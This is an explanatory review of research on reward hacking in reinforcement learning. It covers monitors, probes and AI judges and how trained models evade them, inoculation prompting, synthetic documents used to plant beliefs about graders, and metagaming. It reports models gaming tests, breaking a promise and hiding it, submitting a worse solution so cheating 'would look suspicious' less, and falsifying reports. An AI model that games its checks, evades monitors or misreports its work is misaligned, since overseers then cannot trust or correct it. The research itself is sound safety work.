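Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, chose in advance which kinds of gaming their monitor would miss. The model, Qwen3-8B, had to combine a list of numbers into a calculation that reached a target, using each number once. It also had to return the function that checked the calculation, so it could game the task in three ways: replace the check with one that always passes, delete the rule about using each number once, or substitute an easier problem. The monitor caught every case of the first and none of the other two.

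Before reinforcement learning, the model gamed in 4.7 percent of attempts and deleted the rule in 1.6 percent. After training without a penalty, it replaced the check in most attempts. After training with a penalty, it never replaced the check but deleted the rule in about 26 percent of attempts. The result was similar for every penalty size, as one would expect when the monitor flags a form of gaming no more often than honest work. The monitor's count of gaming had fallen to zero, and Ward and colleagues point out that a developer relying on that count might conclude that the model had stopped gaming.

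The researchers saw the same thing in a toy task with a much smaller model. The model answered simple questions and earned a bonus for using any of four emphatic words, three of which the monitor could detect. It often used both "actually" and "indeed" when there was no penalty for detected gaming, but with the penalty it settled on "indeed", which the monitor missed and few readers would find odd in a sentence such as "A banana is indeed yellow".

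### Three tasks, ten runs each

The monitors in those experiments were designed to miss some kinds of gaming entirely, whereas a real monitor catches some instances of most kinds. Wong, Engels and Nanda tested more realistic monitors in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, presented at ICML in 2026. They trained Qwen3-4B on three tasks and repeated every experiment with ten random seeds. No prompt or earlier training encouraged the model to game the tasks.

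| Task | What earned reward | How the model gamed |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Redefining the function that runs the tests |
| Medical chat | 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer, 0.5 for agreeing with a mistaken patient | Endorsing the patient's wrong diagnosis |
| Biography | Number of facts, share of them that are true, and quality | Adding invented facts |

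The second and third tasks are closer to subtle gaming, since a wrong diagnosis or an invented fact looks normal to a reader who doesn't know the correct answer. The researchers could recognise these errors because they had the physician's answers.

The experiments used two kinds of monitor. The first was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, trained on data from other tasks. The second was an AI judge that read the answers and was given a general description of gaming that didn't mention the particular loophole. The model wrote no chain of thought for either monitor to use.

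On the coding task, Wong and colleagues counted a run as gaming if exploits came to outnumber correct answers or if correct answers collapsed. All the runs without a monitor met that definition, as did most runs with a basic penalty, whichever monitor applied it. Coding performance ended slightly above the untrained model's when the monitor was the judge and slightly below it when the monitor was the probe.

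Inaccuracy alone doesn't explain the failure. The researchers also built artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. These were 70 or 90 percent accurate, yet they suppressed gaming at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was equal or higher. A model can learn to exploit a real monitor's errors because they follow patterns, which random errors don't.

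The penalty favours honest work only if the monitor keeps catching most of the gaming and honest attempts succeed often enough. With the artificial monitor at 90 percent accuracy and a penalty of 3, gaming earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt that succeeds 35 percent of the time earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25, where the last term is the average penalty from false alarms. This is more than gaming earns as long as the monitor catches over 75 percent of it. At a success rate of 20 percent, where the model began on these problems, honest work also earns 0.8, so the penalty gives the model no incentive to prefer it.

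On easier problems, where the starting success rate was 49 percent, only 60 percent of unmonitored runs gamed, and gaming began about 70 steps later on average.

The real judge's detection accuracy fell by 43 percent in the first three runs. Three other AI judges not used in training lost 30 to 34 percent of their accuracy on the same answers. A second judge is therefore a poor independent check if it reads the same text in much the same way, although Wong and colleagues acknowledge that stronger judges or better prompts might have done better. More capable judges lost less accuracy during training, but all the judges had performed about equally well on labelled examples beforehand, so a developer could not have used that kind of test to identify the better ones.

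Larger penalties or more sensitive monitors suppressed more gaming but also produced more evasion. In the harshest setting, 40 percent of runs degenerated until the model gave only wrong answers.

Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned to the other two tasks. They made the monitor more sensitive, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used a more capable judge. When using the probe, they discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them.

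| Task and monitor | Basic version | Improved version, compared with no monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat, probe | No reduction | Gaming down 22.4 points |
| Medical chat, judge | Some reduction | Gaming down 23.2 points |
| Biography, probe | No reduction | Gaming down 9 points |
| Biography, judge | No reduction | Gaming down 86.2 points |

In medical chat, both improved versions reduced flattery to the level of a model trained without any reward for it, with little or no loss of correct answers. This is the best evidence here that a penalty can reduce gaming that readers easily miss. Such an attempt can also fail, as with the biography probe, which caught 68 percent of cases in its own training data but only about 30 percent of the gaming that arose as the model learned. The conference abstract reports that gaming fell to 0 percent on these tasks, but the full text from November concludes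 that no method fully removed gaming without affecting performance.

### Evasion, or a change in what the model represents

A probe can stop flagging an exploit either because the model's answers have changed or because its internal activity has. Wong and colleagues distinguished the two by running the original model and the trained model on the same answers. If the probe's score is lower for the trained model, the internal activity must have changed. In the coding runs, the answers changed first, towards exploits that the probe had always missed. The internal activity changed later, once gaming was already common.

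They regard the shift as learned evasion. Penalising reasoning text carries a similar risk. According to Wong and colleagues, OpenAI found in 2025 that such penalties can obscure the reasoning without stopping the gaming.

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al., 2026) offers a competing interpretation, in which training changes whether the model represents the behaviour as deceptive at all. A model that has earned reward thousands of times for redefining a test function may come to process this as ordinary programming. A probe for deception would then find none, even though the model had not learned to hide it. If this is right, the probe could stop detecting the behaviour without any penalty in training, so developers couldn't keep the probe reliable just by leaving it out of the reward.

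Some of the evidence favours evasion as the explanation for the shift in the probe's readings. When Wong and colleagues discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them, the readings did not shift, although models in some runs still gamed the objective. The readings also shifted more when the monitor contributed more to the reward, but the correlation was only 0.24. In another experiment, they trained the probe on examples of the same exploit from three earlier runs. With new seeds, this probe kept gaming low, but its readings shifted at least as much as the basic probe's had. That counts against the idea that long practice at gaming causes the shift, because these models had little practice. It also means that a monitor can deteriorate while the gaming rate stays low.

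The two readings may each be right about different monitors. A probe for deception depends on how the model represents what it is doing, while a probe for a specific exploit may detect the exploit regardless of how the model represents it.

### A monitor that kept up with the model

*HackTrace* reports more encouraging results, using a detector that monitors a coding model's internal activity as the model writes. Jiang, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems where it could see the tests but not edit them. The reward was 1 for passing the visible tests, minus the detector's score (between 0 and 1) times a weight. Another AI model labelled the passing solutions as honest or cheating, and hidden tests checked whether they worked.

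The next table gives results on new problems. Some of the training problems had wrong tests that only a shortcut could pass.

| Penalty weight | Passing solutions that cheated | Attempts that passed honestly | Attempts that also passed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 8.2% | 5.8% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% | 5.8% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% | 13.8% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% | 15.6% |

A penalty weight of 0.5 had almost no effect, because a detected shortcut still received a reward of about 0.5, more than an honest failure. At a weight of 10, the model rarely cheated and solved nearly three times as many problems properly. The detector also remained accurate as the model changed. In a shorter replication with a 14-billion-parameter model, its AUROC on the trained model's work was 0.993.

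The last two columns give a rough idea of whether subtler gaming replaced the cheating. If a solution passes the visible tests and the labeller finds no shortcut, but it fails the hidden tests, it could be an honest failure or gaming that the labeller missed. Among solutions that passed the visible tests with no shortcut found, 29 percent failed the hidden tests without a penalty and 43 percent with the heaviest one. The increase might mean that the model was gaming in subtler ways, or that it was honestly attempting problems it used to cheat on and getting some of them wrong. When all the training problems had correct tests, the share was about 39 percent with or without the penalty, which makes the second explanation more likely.

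Jiang and colleagues also tried a low-compute detector based on word frequencies in the code. Its AUROC on the model's passing solutions began at 0.96 and fell to 0.14 by step 240, far worse than guessing. The detector missed 339 of 344 shortcuts, and cheating returned to 46 percent of passing solutions. The HackTrace detector, which was not used in that run, flagged 96 percent of the shortcuts. HackTrace relied on different evidence from the word-frequency detector, whereas Wong's spare judges, which lost accuracy along with the judge in use, read the same text as that judge.

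These results depend on a prompt telling the model that printing the expected outputs would count as success. Without such encouragement, it took shortcuts in only 0.9 percent of attempts. The shortcuts also left traces in the finished code, which flattery would not do.

### What a silent monitor means

In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared two ways of using a monitor. They prepared monitors on GPT-OSS-20B before it learned to game, using another model's stories of gaming and honest work. They then trained GPT-OSS-20B on coding problems whose grader had three known weaknesses. The prompt described the weaknesses and told the model not to use them, but exploiting them could still earn reward.

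In reward shaping, the monitor lowers the score of flagged attempts, and the model learns from the altered scores. A direct loss penalty instead adds the monitor's output to the quantity that training minimises. The training algorithm can then calculate which parameter changes would lower that output, whether or not they affect the model's behaviour.

Reward shaping kept gaming near zero in all three seeds for 720 steps, twice the length of the original training. The models also solved more new problems without gaming than models trained without a monitor did. A much simpler probe worked about as well as the researchers' method. When the researchers replayed 278 known examples of gaming through the trained models, both monitors still flagged nearly all the examples.

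The direct-penalty experiment used four monitors with three seeds each, for twelve runs. Gaming stayed low in two runs and eventually rose in the other ten. By step 720, the monitors in all twelve had stopped flagging the known examples of gaming.

So the monitors were equally silent in the two runs where the model had almost stopped gaming and the ten where it gamed freely, and a developer who saw only the alarms could not have told them apart. One of the four monitors still ranked gaming passages above clean ones with an AUROC of 0.99, but all its scores had dropped below the alarm threshold. Lowering the threshold might have restored the monitor, though Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not test this in continued training.

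Replaying known examples takes little effort and would have exposed the failed monitors in these runs. It wouldn't have helped with Ward's number puzzle, where the monitor still recognised the old trick perfectly but the model had switched to another. Only a separate measure of true gaming would catch both problems, and that measure can miss gaming too. Ustaomeroglu and Qu counted gaming with rules for the three known exploits. In a related experiment, they altered the model's internal activity as it wrote, and exploits of the grader fell from 24 of 64 answers to none. An AI judge still found programs with hard-coded test answers, including one that passed the recorded tests by returning stored strings in order.

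### Repairing the grader or discarding flagged attempts

A developer can also remove the reward for gaming, as METR recommended. An earlier study, *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025), compared several options on the coding task, with three seeds for each.

| Response | Gaming after training |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Grader repaired | About 0% |
| Penalty, perfect monitor | About 0% |
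| Flagged attempts discarded, perfect monitor | 0.9% |
| Permission given during training | From low to nearly total, depending on the run |

Repairing a flawed grader or training environment leaves no exploit to learn and no monitor to evade, but somebody has to find the flaw first. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reports renewed efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour, and warns that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. In the 2025 study, models trained on the repaired grader also solved fewer problems than models trained on the flawed one with a perfect monitor, which surprised the researchers.

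Discarding flagged attempts means that the model learns nothing from them. In the 2025 study, this reduced coding performance by about 2.3 points less than penalties did at equal monitor accuracy, but gaming emerged more often. Part of the reason is that discarding attempts raises the share of undetected gaming among those that remain. If the monitor misses 20 cases of gaming in a batch of 256 attempts, they make up 8 percent of what the model learns from when nothing is discarded, and 36 percent when 200 other attempts are discarded.

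The 2025 study also found that a probe-based penalty removed gaming entirely, whereas most such runs failed in the 2026 study. Only the 2025 probe had been trained on examples of the same loophole. Developers have no such examples for gaming that nobody has yet described.

### Giving permission

The remaining option, which looks perverse, is to ask for the unwanted behaviour during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) use training prompts that instruct the model to, for example, hard-code a solution to pass the tests, and they remove this instruction after training. The idea is that a model which cheats on request is following instructions, so training is less likely to teach it to cheat when nobody has asked.

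*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes an Anthropic model that learned to game coding tasks and also began to attempt sabotage and cooperate with malicious users. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat, but The Decoder reports that it remained misaligned when programming. When the training prompts described gaming as acceptable, the model still learned to game the tasks but did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

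Giving a model permission to game therefore limits what else it learns from gaming, but reduces the gaming itself less reliably. The results were very uneven in the 2025 coding study, and in Ward's number puzzle permission reduced gaming without eliminating it.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that some of the wider misbehaviour may only be dormant. They trained models on insecure code or obvious lies, with prompts that made these acceptable. The models then behaved well on standard questions, but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the ones used in training. Harmless prompts of a similar form could trigger this, as could prompts with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but still present when the models trained on their own answers or on answers with reasoning, which is closer to how Anthropic used the method.

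Two later studies found the same weakness. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the prompts that brought back the most misbehaviour produced internal activity similar to the training prompt's. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a variant built around an invented word, and every related cue increased misbehaviour. Negating the training prompt often failed to prevent it. When a model shows no misbehaviour on standard questions, the test may therefore just lack the cue, much as a monitor that flags nothing may have missed the gaming.

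### Confining what the model learns from gaming

*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, 2026) proposes a way to use a faulty monitor without penalising the attempts it flags. The method adds two sets of new parameters to the model. Unflagged attempts update both sets, but flagged attempts update only one, which the developers delete after training. Because the monitor never changes the reward, the model gets no extra reward for evading it.

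In the number puzzle, the model replaced the check in up to 38 percent of attempts during training. After the deletion, gaming of every kind was close to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When the updates weren't sorted, deletion left gaming at roughly 22 percent. The two tricks that the monitor couldn't see never became more common, presumably because the model could earn the same reward with the visible one.

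Hu and colleagues note that the experiments cover only small models and simple monitors. The hidden tricks were also similar to the visible one, since all three involved tampering with the supplied code. It is less clear that deleting what a model learned from overwriting tests would remove a habit of flattery.

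## Experiments on whether a model serves the task or the grader

A model can stop gaming its tests without anyone knowing why. Suppose two coding models both leave the test files alone, one because its developers want working software, the other because it expects the grader to penalise edits. As long as the grader penalises edits, the two models produce the same work, and nobody can tell them apart by reading it, however much time or expertise they have.

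Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI models, worked with OpenAI on a way to distinguish models that serve the task from models that serve the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking if it chooses its behaviour according to what it believes its grader rewards. A high score alone doesn't make a system reward-seeking. The boat that circled in CoastRunners, for example, earned plenty of points but had no notion of a grader.

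Whether a model serves the task or the grader matters when the grader is mistaken or absent. Serving the grader is also hard to train away. Developers usually correct a wrong lesson by adding training examples where it leads to different behaviour from the right one. But training rewards whatever the grader approves, so a model that predicts its grader correctly gets full reward on the new examples too. Safety tests have the same weakness if the model behaves well because it expects to be graded.

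### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The study's method is called contrastive synthetic document finetuning. It gives two copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader and compares what they do:

1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's automatic code grader favours list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and OpenAI's leadership wants ordinary loops.
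2. An AI model expands this into about 9,200 documents, such as style guides, meeting transcripts and training manuals. Half concern the grader and half the leadership.
3. The researchers train one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Both copies get the same programming tasks, which mention neither preference, and the researchers count how often each copy uses comprehensions.

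The result is a difference between two rates:

gap = (rate when the grader prefers comprehensions) − (rate when the leadership prefers them).

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90 percent of its answers and the second in 30 percent, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the leadership would have a negative gap.

The documents describe only what people and graders want. If they also described AI models using comprehensions, the copy might simply imitate those models.

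The documents include a second party because early experiments with one party at a time failed. In one, researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law required comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law and switched to comprehensions. Similarly, a model that cares only about users might adopt the grader's favourite style because it assumes users like it too. It can't assume this if the documents describe users who want the opposite.

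Stating the conflict in the prompt would take much less work, but a model might reject the claims, which are false and often implausible (OpenAI's executives have no known views on loops), or suspect a test. Højmark and colleagues tried this method anyway. They correctly identified the favoured party when they had instructed a model to favour one, and found that checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in training, tended to favour the grader. They could not determine which checkpoint favoured it more, because the order changed depending on which part of the prompt contained the conflict.

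When the conflict was in the user's message, GPT-5.5's results showed gaps of 19 and 40 points in the grader's favour. After the researchers added one line encouraging it to think about being tested, the gaps reversed to 9 and 5 points against the grader. In one record, GPT-5.5 wrote that the conflict might be a "trap". Another model chose to follow the users because it expected graders to reward that, so siding with the users was not evidence of loyalty to them.

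### What the o3 checkpoints did

Højmark and colleagues applied the full method to four o3 checkpoints from a stretch of reinforcement learning that trained only capabilities. None had received safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

The first experiments used three harmless Python style choices and 14 coding tests. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the other party was users, the leadership or EU law. The growth was uneven, and on one test the gap between the grader and users more likely shrank than grew. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed less, although the one between users and EU law probably grew a little.

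The next experiment tested honesty instead of style. The model had to finish a programming task that required a restricted editing tool. To get the necessary rights, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool, so it could finish the task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise after training on each set of documents.

| What the documents describe | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
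|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

In a second test, the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before it had seen any documents, so the documents did not make an honest model dishonest. Nearly all the change came from the other set, which cut the rate to 9 percent. On the early checkpoint, both sets cut the rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that documents about honesty and promises make any model more inclined to keep its word. This effect should apply to both copies, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

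The 9 percent is not evidence of respect for the developers either, since in those documents the leadership wanted the task finished. The late checkpoint sided with the grader both times. In one record the researchers picked out, it recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, and reasoned that its answers are usually graded on whether the tests pass. It then made the promise, broke it and didn't tell the user.

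### After training to game

Redwood Research supplied two more models, versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that had learned to edit test files during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues compared each with the original model. On short Python tasks that could be written with comprehensions or loops, the average gap in favour of the grader's choice rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi. Redwood's staff already had the impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more deeply than Kimi.

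The documents never mentioned editing tests, so models that had practised an obvious exploit had also become more willing to follow the grader on a point of style, where a reviewer would see nothing wrong. The cause of the change is less certain, because the comparison doesn't include a model that went through the same reinforcement learning with a grader it couldn't exploit. The extra training alone may account for some of the rise.

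Højmark and colleagues also checked that these models still gamed after the document training. The gpt-oss-120b version edited the test file in only 2 percent of attempts, no more often than the original. But it passed a deliberately impossible test 39 percent of the time, against 16 percent for the original, by adding a special case to its program. So the tendency to game survived, but the document training may have changed how the model games. This casts doubt on the method's assumption that the documents change only the intended belief.

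### Could something else explain the gap?

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps always favoured the party that each version was trained to please. On the three other tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They blame this on weak training and point out that the original model already leaned towards the grader.

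A more serious possibility is that late checkpoints make more use of the documents. All the o3 checkpoints could recall the grader's preference when asked directly, but the late checkpoint mentioned the documents' contents more often while programming. On ten of the coding tests, such mentions appeared in about 1 percent of the early checkpoint's longest reasoning traces and 11 percent of the late checkpoint's. The average gap still grew when the researchers kept only the records in which a checkpoint recalled the preferences correctly. But that filter discarded about 99 percent or more of the early checkpoint's records on each of those ten tests, so the control is weak.

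The late checkpoint might also connect programming with graders more readily than with executives or EU law. The researchers suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but have not done so.

*Measuring Reward Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports little sign that the models doubted the facts implanted through documents. AI readers scanned about 80,000 records for such doubts, and people reviewed the most suspicious records and confirmed one case. This kind of scan can find only doubts that a model writes down, and future models may be more suspicious. In the paper's online discussion, one reader asked whether the method works partly because no developer yet uses it in training.

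So far, the main evidence of growth comes from one training run of one model, mostly on short tasks. The researchers also had to revise the documents many times before the method worked reliably. If a new model showed no gap, they could not be sure whether the model wasn't reward-seeking or had not absorbed what the documents said.

### What models write about their graders

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI read what o3 wrote about its grader over the same stretch of its training, which is simpler than training dozens of copies of a model. In tabletop games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. They use the word for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario of its task.

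Metagaming became more common during training, both on safety tests and on hard engineering tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, which also occurred on a test where reasoning length barely changed. A narrower measure, explicit awareness of being in a safety test, rose from 2 to 20.6 percent on safety tests but stayed at zero on the engineering tasks. A monitor that looked only for such remarks would have missed the increase in metagaming on the engineering tasks. Successful exploits stayed very rare during this period, so counting them would have given developers no warning either.

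A model's reasoning sometimes shows that it is taking the grader into account. On an impossible coding task, a late checkpoint's reasoning included the question of whether hidden tests would expose its workaround. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic case in which Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The mediocre score alone would have given a grader no reason to suspect cheating.

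More often, the text doesn't explain what the model does next. The o3 checkpoint switched between calling its situation an evaluation and a training environment, and considered many guesses about what would earn reward. In one test it gave private answers to a survey about its wish for power, then had to send a copy to a safety board. As training went on, it considered more and more possible rewards in that test, but the share of records in which it misbehaved ended close to where it began. It also used the obscure terms "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be checking it, which the researchers recognised only after extensive reading by hand.

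A model can also think about its grader and then do what the user wants, or follow the grader without mentioning it. On a set of tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30 to 32 percent of records but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. So in at least 7 percent of records, the checkpoints took such actions without any written reasoning about graders.

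Safety training made the text even harder to interpret. On the test about falsified reports, metagaming fell from 54.9 percent of records in the late checkpoint to 2.7 percent in the o3 that OpenAI deployed, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had become honest for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about graders. On the impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent, and on a test of deliberate underperformance it more than doubled.

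Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use, at least in writing. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of sampled coding conversations inside OpenAI and 0.03 percent of sampled ChatGPT replies.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Since a model's written reasoning may be misleading, another approach is to measure how much of it the model needed. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) do this in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, assuming that exploiting a flaw usually takes less effort than doing the task. Their method, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), is unrelated to the TRACE benchmark of labelled coding records from *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026).

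The method cuts off the reasoning in a finished answer at some point and forces the model to answer immediately. For maths problems, the researchers do this five times at each cut and average the reward. They repeat this at several cuts, plot the reward against the share of reasoning kept, and calculate the area under the curve. In the invented example below, two answers both earn full reward when complete.

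| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model solves the problem | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| Model uses a leaked answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.93 |

The second model could have answered almost at once, so it did not need most of its reasoning. The method flags an answer if its area is larger than the same model's average before reinforcement learning.

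Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained small models on maths problems with one of two planted flaws. In one version, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as the problem's ID number. In the other, the grader accepted any negative number. Models exploited the first flaw by writing a plausible derivation that ended at the leaked answer, sometimes after contradicting an earlier result. With the second flaw, they worked through the problem as usual and put a minus sign in front of the final number.

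The researchers scored the method by F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct and is 1 for a perfect detector. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on leaked maths answers, the method's F1 was close to 1. A 72-billion-parameter monitor that read the model's reasoning levelled off near 0.7 and relied mostly on errors of logic. On programming problems with leaked solutions, the method's F1 was about 0.6 and the text monitor's was below 0.1.

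The method can also help find a flaw that nobody has described. In another experiment, only about a quarter of the maths problems had leaked answers. The researchers sorted the responses into two groups by their areas and asked an AI model to compare the groups. The model correctly identified the ID numbers as the loophole. It failed to find the loophole when the same responses were grouped by the text monitor's verdicts.

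The simplest exploits seem to be the ones that don't show up in a model's reasoning. In one variation, the hint was a calculation such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of the number 12. Models took longer to learn the trick and had to work out the answer in their reasoning, where the large text monitor could detect it. A developer could therefore use the two methods together.

The method fails when there is no reasoning to cut. One small coding model learned to skip its reasoning entirely, so the researchers had to exclude the model. Multiple-choice questions are also a problem, because a model can guess the answer without working it out. The method would probably work poorly on flattery too, because neither a flattering reply nor a frank one needs much reasoning.

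Some models also keep writing long after they have found the answer, which makes honest work look like gaming. If the original model already games, the threshold will be too high and will miss some cases. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect that if developers penalised large areas during training, models would learn to game only after a full chain of reasoning, but they did not test this.

### Reading internal activity

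Classifiers that read a model's internal activity don't depend on its written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues summarise two results of this kind from Anthropic. In about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, a monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, internal activity differed between training environments that were easy to exploit and those that weren't. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward, so the representation was influencing its behaviour.

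Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tried to detect gaming while a model is still writing. They trained two versions of each of three small models, one on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of gaming. For each of the last four layers, they converted the internal activity into more interpretable features and trained a simple classifier to recognise which version the activity came from. The monitor averages the classifiers' estimates over the reasoning or the answer, and flags that text if the average is at least 0.5.

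The researchers then tested the monitor on model versions it had not seen, whose training data contained between 5 and 90 percent gaming examples. GPT-4o judged the finished answers, and the researchers treated its judgments as correct.

| Share of gaming examples in training | Falcon F1 | Llama F1 | Qwen F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

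These scores are less impressive than they look. If a model games in 90 percent of its answers, a monitor that flags every answer gets an F1 of 0.95. The classifiers also learned to recognise which version of the model wrote a text, and a version trained on gaming can still answer honestly. The monitor may therefore be better at detecting that a model was trained on gaming than at identifying which of its answers are gamed.

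The timing of the signal also differed when the models reasoned before answering: in Llama the signal started high and faded, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. A monitor that stopped reading early might do well on Llama but miss much of the gaming in Qwen. All of this comes from a single benchmark.

*HackTrace* avoids the labelling problem by judging each coding attempt separately. It also counts failed shortcuts as gaming, as when an agent deletes one test and then fails another. On problems with editable tests, detectors trained only on successful exploits ranked attempts at gaming with an AUROC between 0.13 and 0.65. Most did worse than guessing because they had learned to label failed attempts as not gaming. The same kinds of detector scored between 0.95 and 0.998 when their training labels covered every attempt.

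A detector that read only the agent's internal activity reached an AUROC of 0.987 on new problems, and it could give a useful estimate before the agent had finished writing. But a simple classifier based on 22 features of the finished files scored 0.985. So when gaming leaves traces in the code, internal activity adds little for a checker who can wait for the finished files. It should be more useful when gaming leaves no such traces, but these experiments did not test that.

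The detectors were also less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of gaming. When the researchers left test tampering out of the training data, the AUROC for detecting it was only 0.76 to 0.82. In a new coding environment, the version that had done best in cross-validation on the training problems scored 0.634, while another scored 0.917, so a developer relying on cross-validation would have chosen the worse of the two.

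## Expert review of work that passed its checks

Detectors need labelled examples, which don't exist for much of the work that people now give to AI agents. For example, no hidden test can settle whether a research paper answers its question. The alternative is to have an expert with enough time carefully review work that a test, an AI judge or a hurried reader has accepted. This is slow, so few researchers have done it, and the best-known early study looks weaker now than when it came out.

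### Wrong answers that people accepted

Developers train many chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from people's ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines whether this training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to notice.

They chose two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it solved algorithmic problems. Both models had 7 billion parameters. The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

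People then judged answers from before and after this training, without knowing which were which, on 250 questions per task. Thirty-five experienced readers had the passage and three minutes for each answer. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers.

| Task | Source of reward in training | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
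|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Model of people's verdicts on arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Model of chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | The two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In the setting in the first row, evaluators misjudged 58.5 percent of all answers after the training, which is worse than chance.

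Programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. But its wrong programs often passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas wrong programs from before the training typically failed the first one. The later programs were also more tangled, with fewer helper functions, so evaluators gave up reading them and relied on testing. In the reading task, the trained model invented more believable evidence, such as statistics, and stuck to one side of the argument. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

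Wen and colleagues also tried a probe of the model's internal activity, but it did little better than guessing at which programs were flawed. A similar probe had been almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

### What a second look at the code found

The study's importance depended on its training being ordinary, with nothing in it that pushed the model to mislead. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and concluded that the training was not ordinary. During training, the software cut each story to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of its length, which left the language model too little text to work out the answer in 86 to 88 percent of cases. The reward model, which judged the answers, did not see the story at all, so it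 had no way to tell whether they were correct.

When they reran the original setup, the model answered with the same letter about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question. They then switched to a newer model, gave both it and the reward model the full story, and let the newer model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the gaming disappeared.

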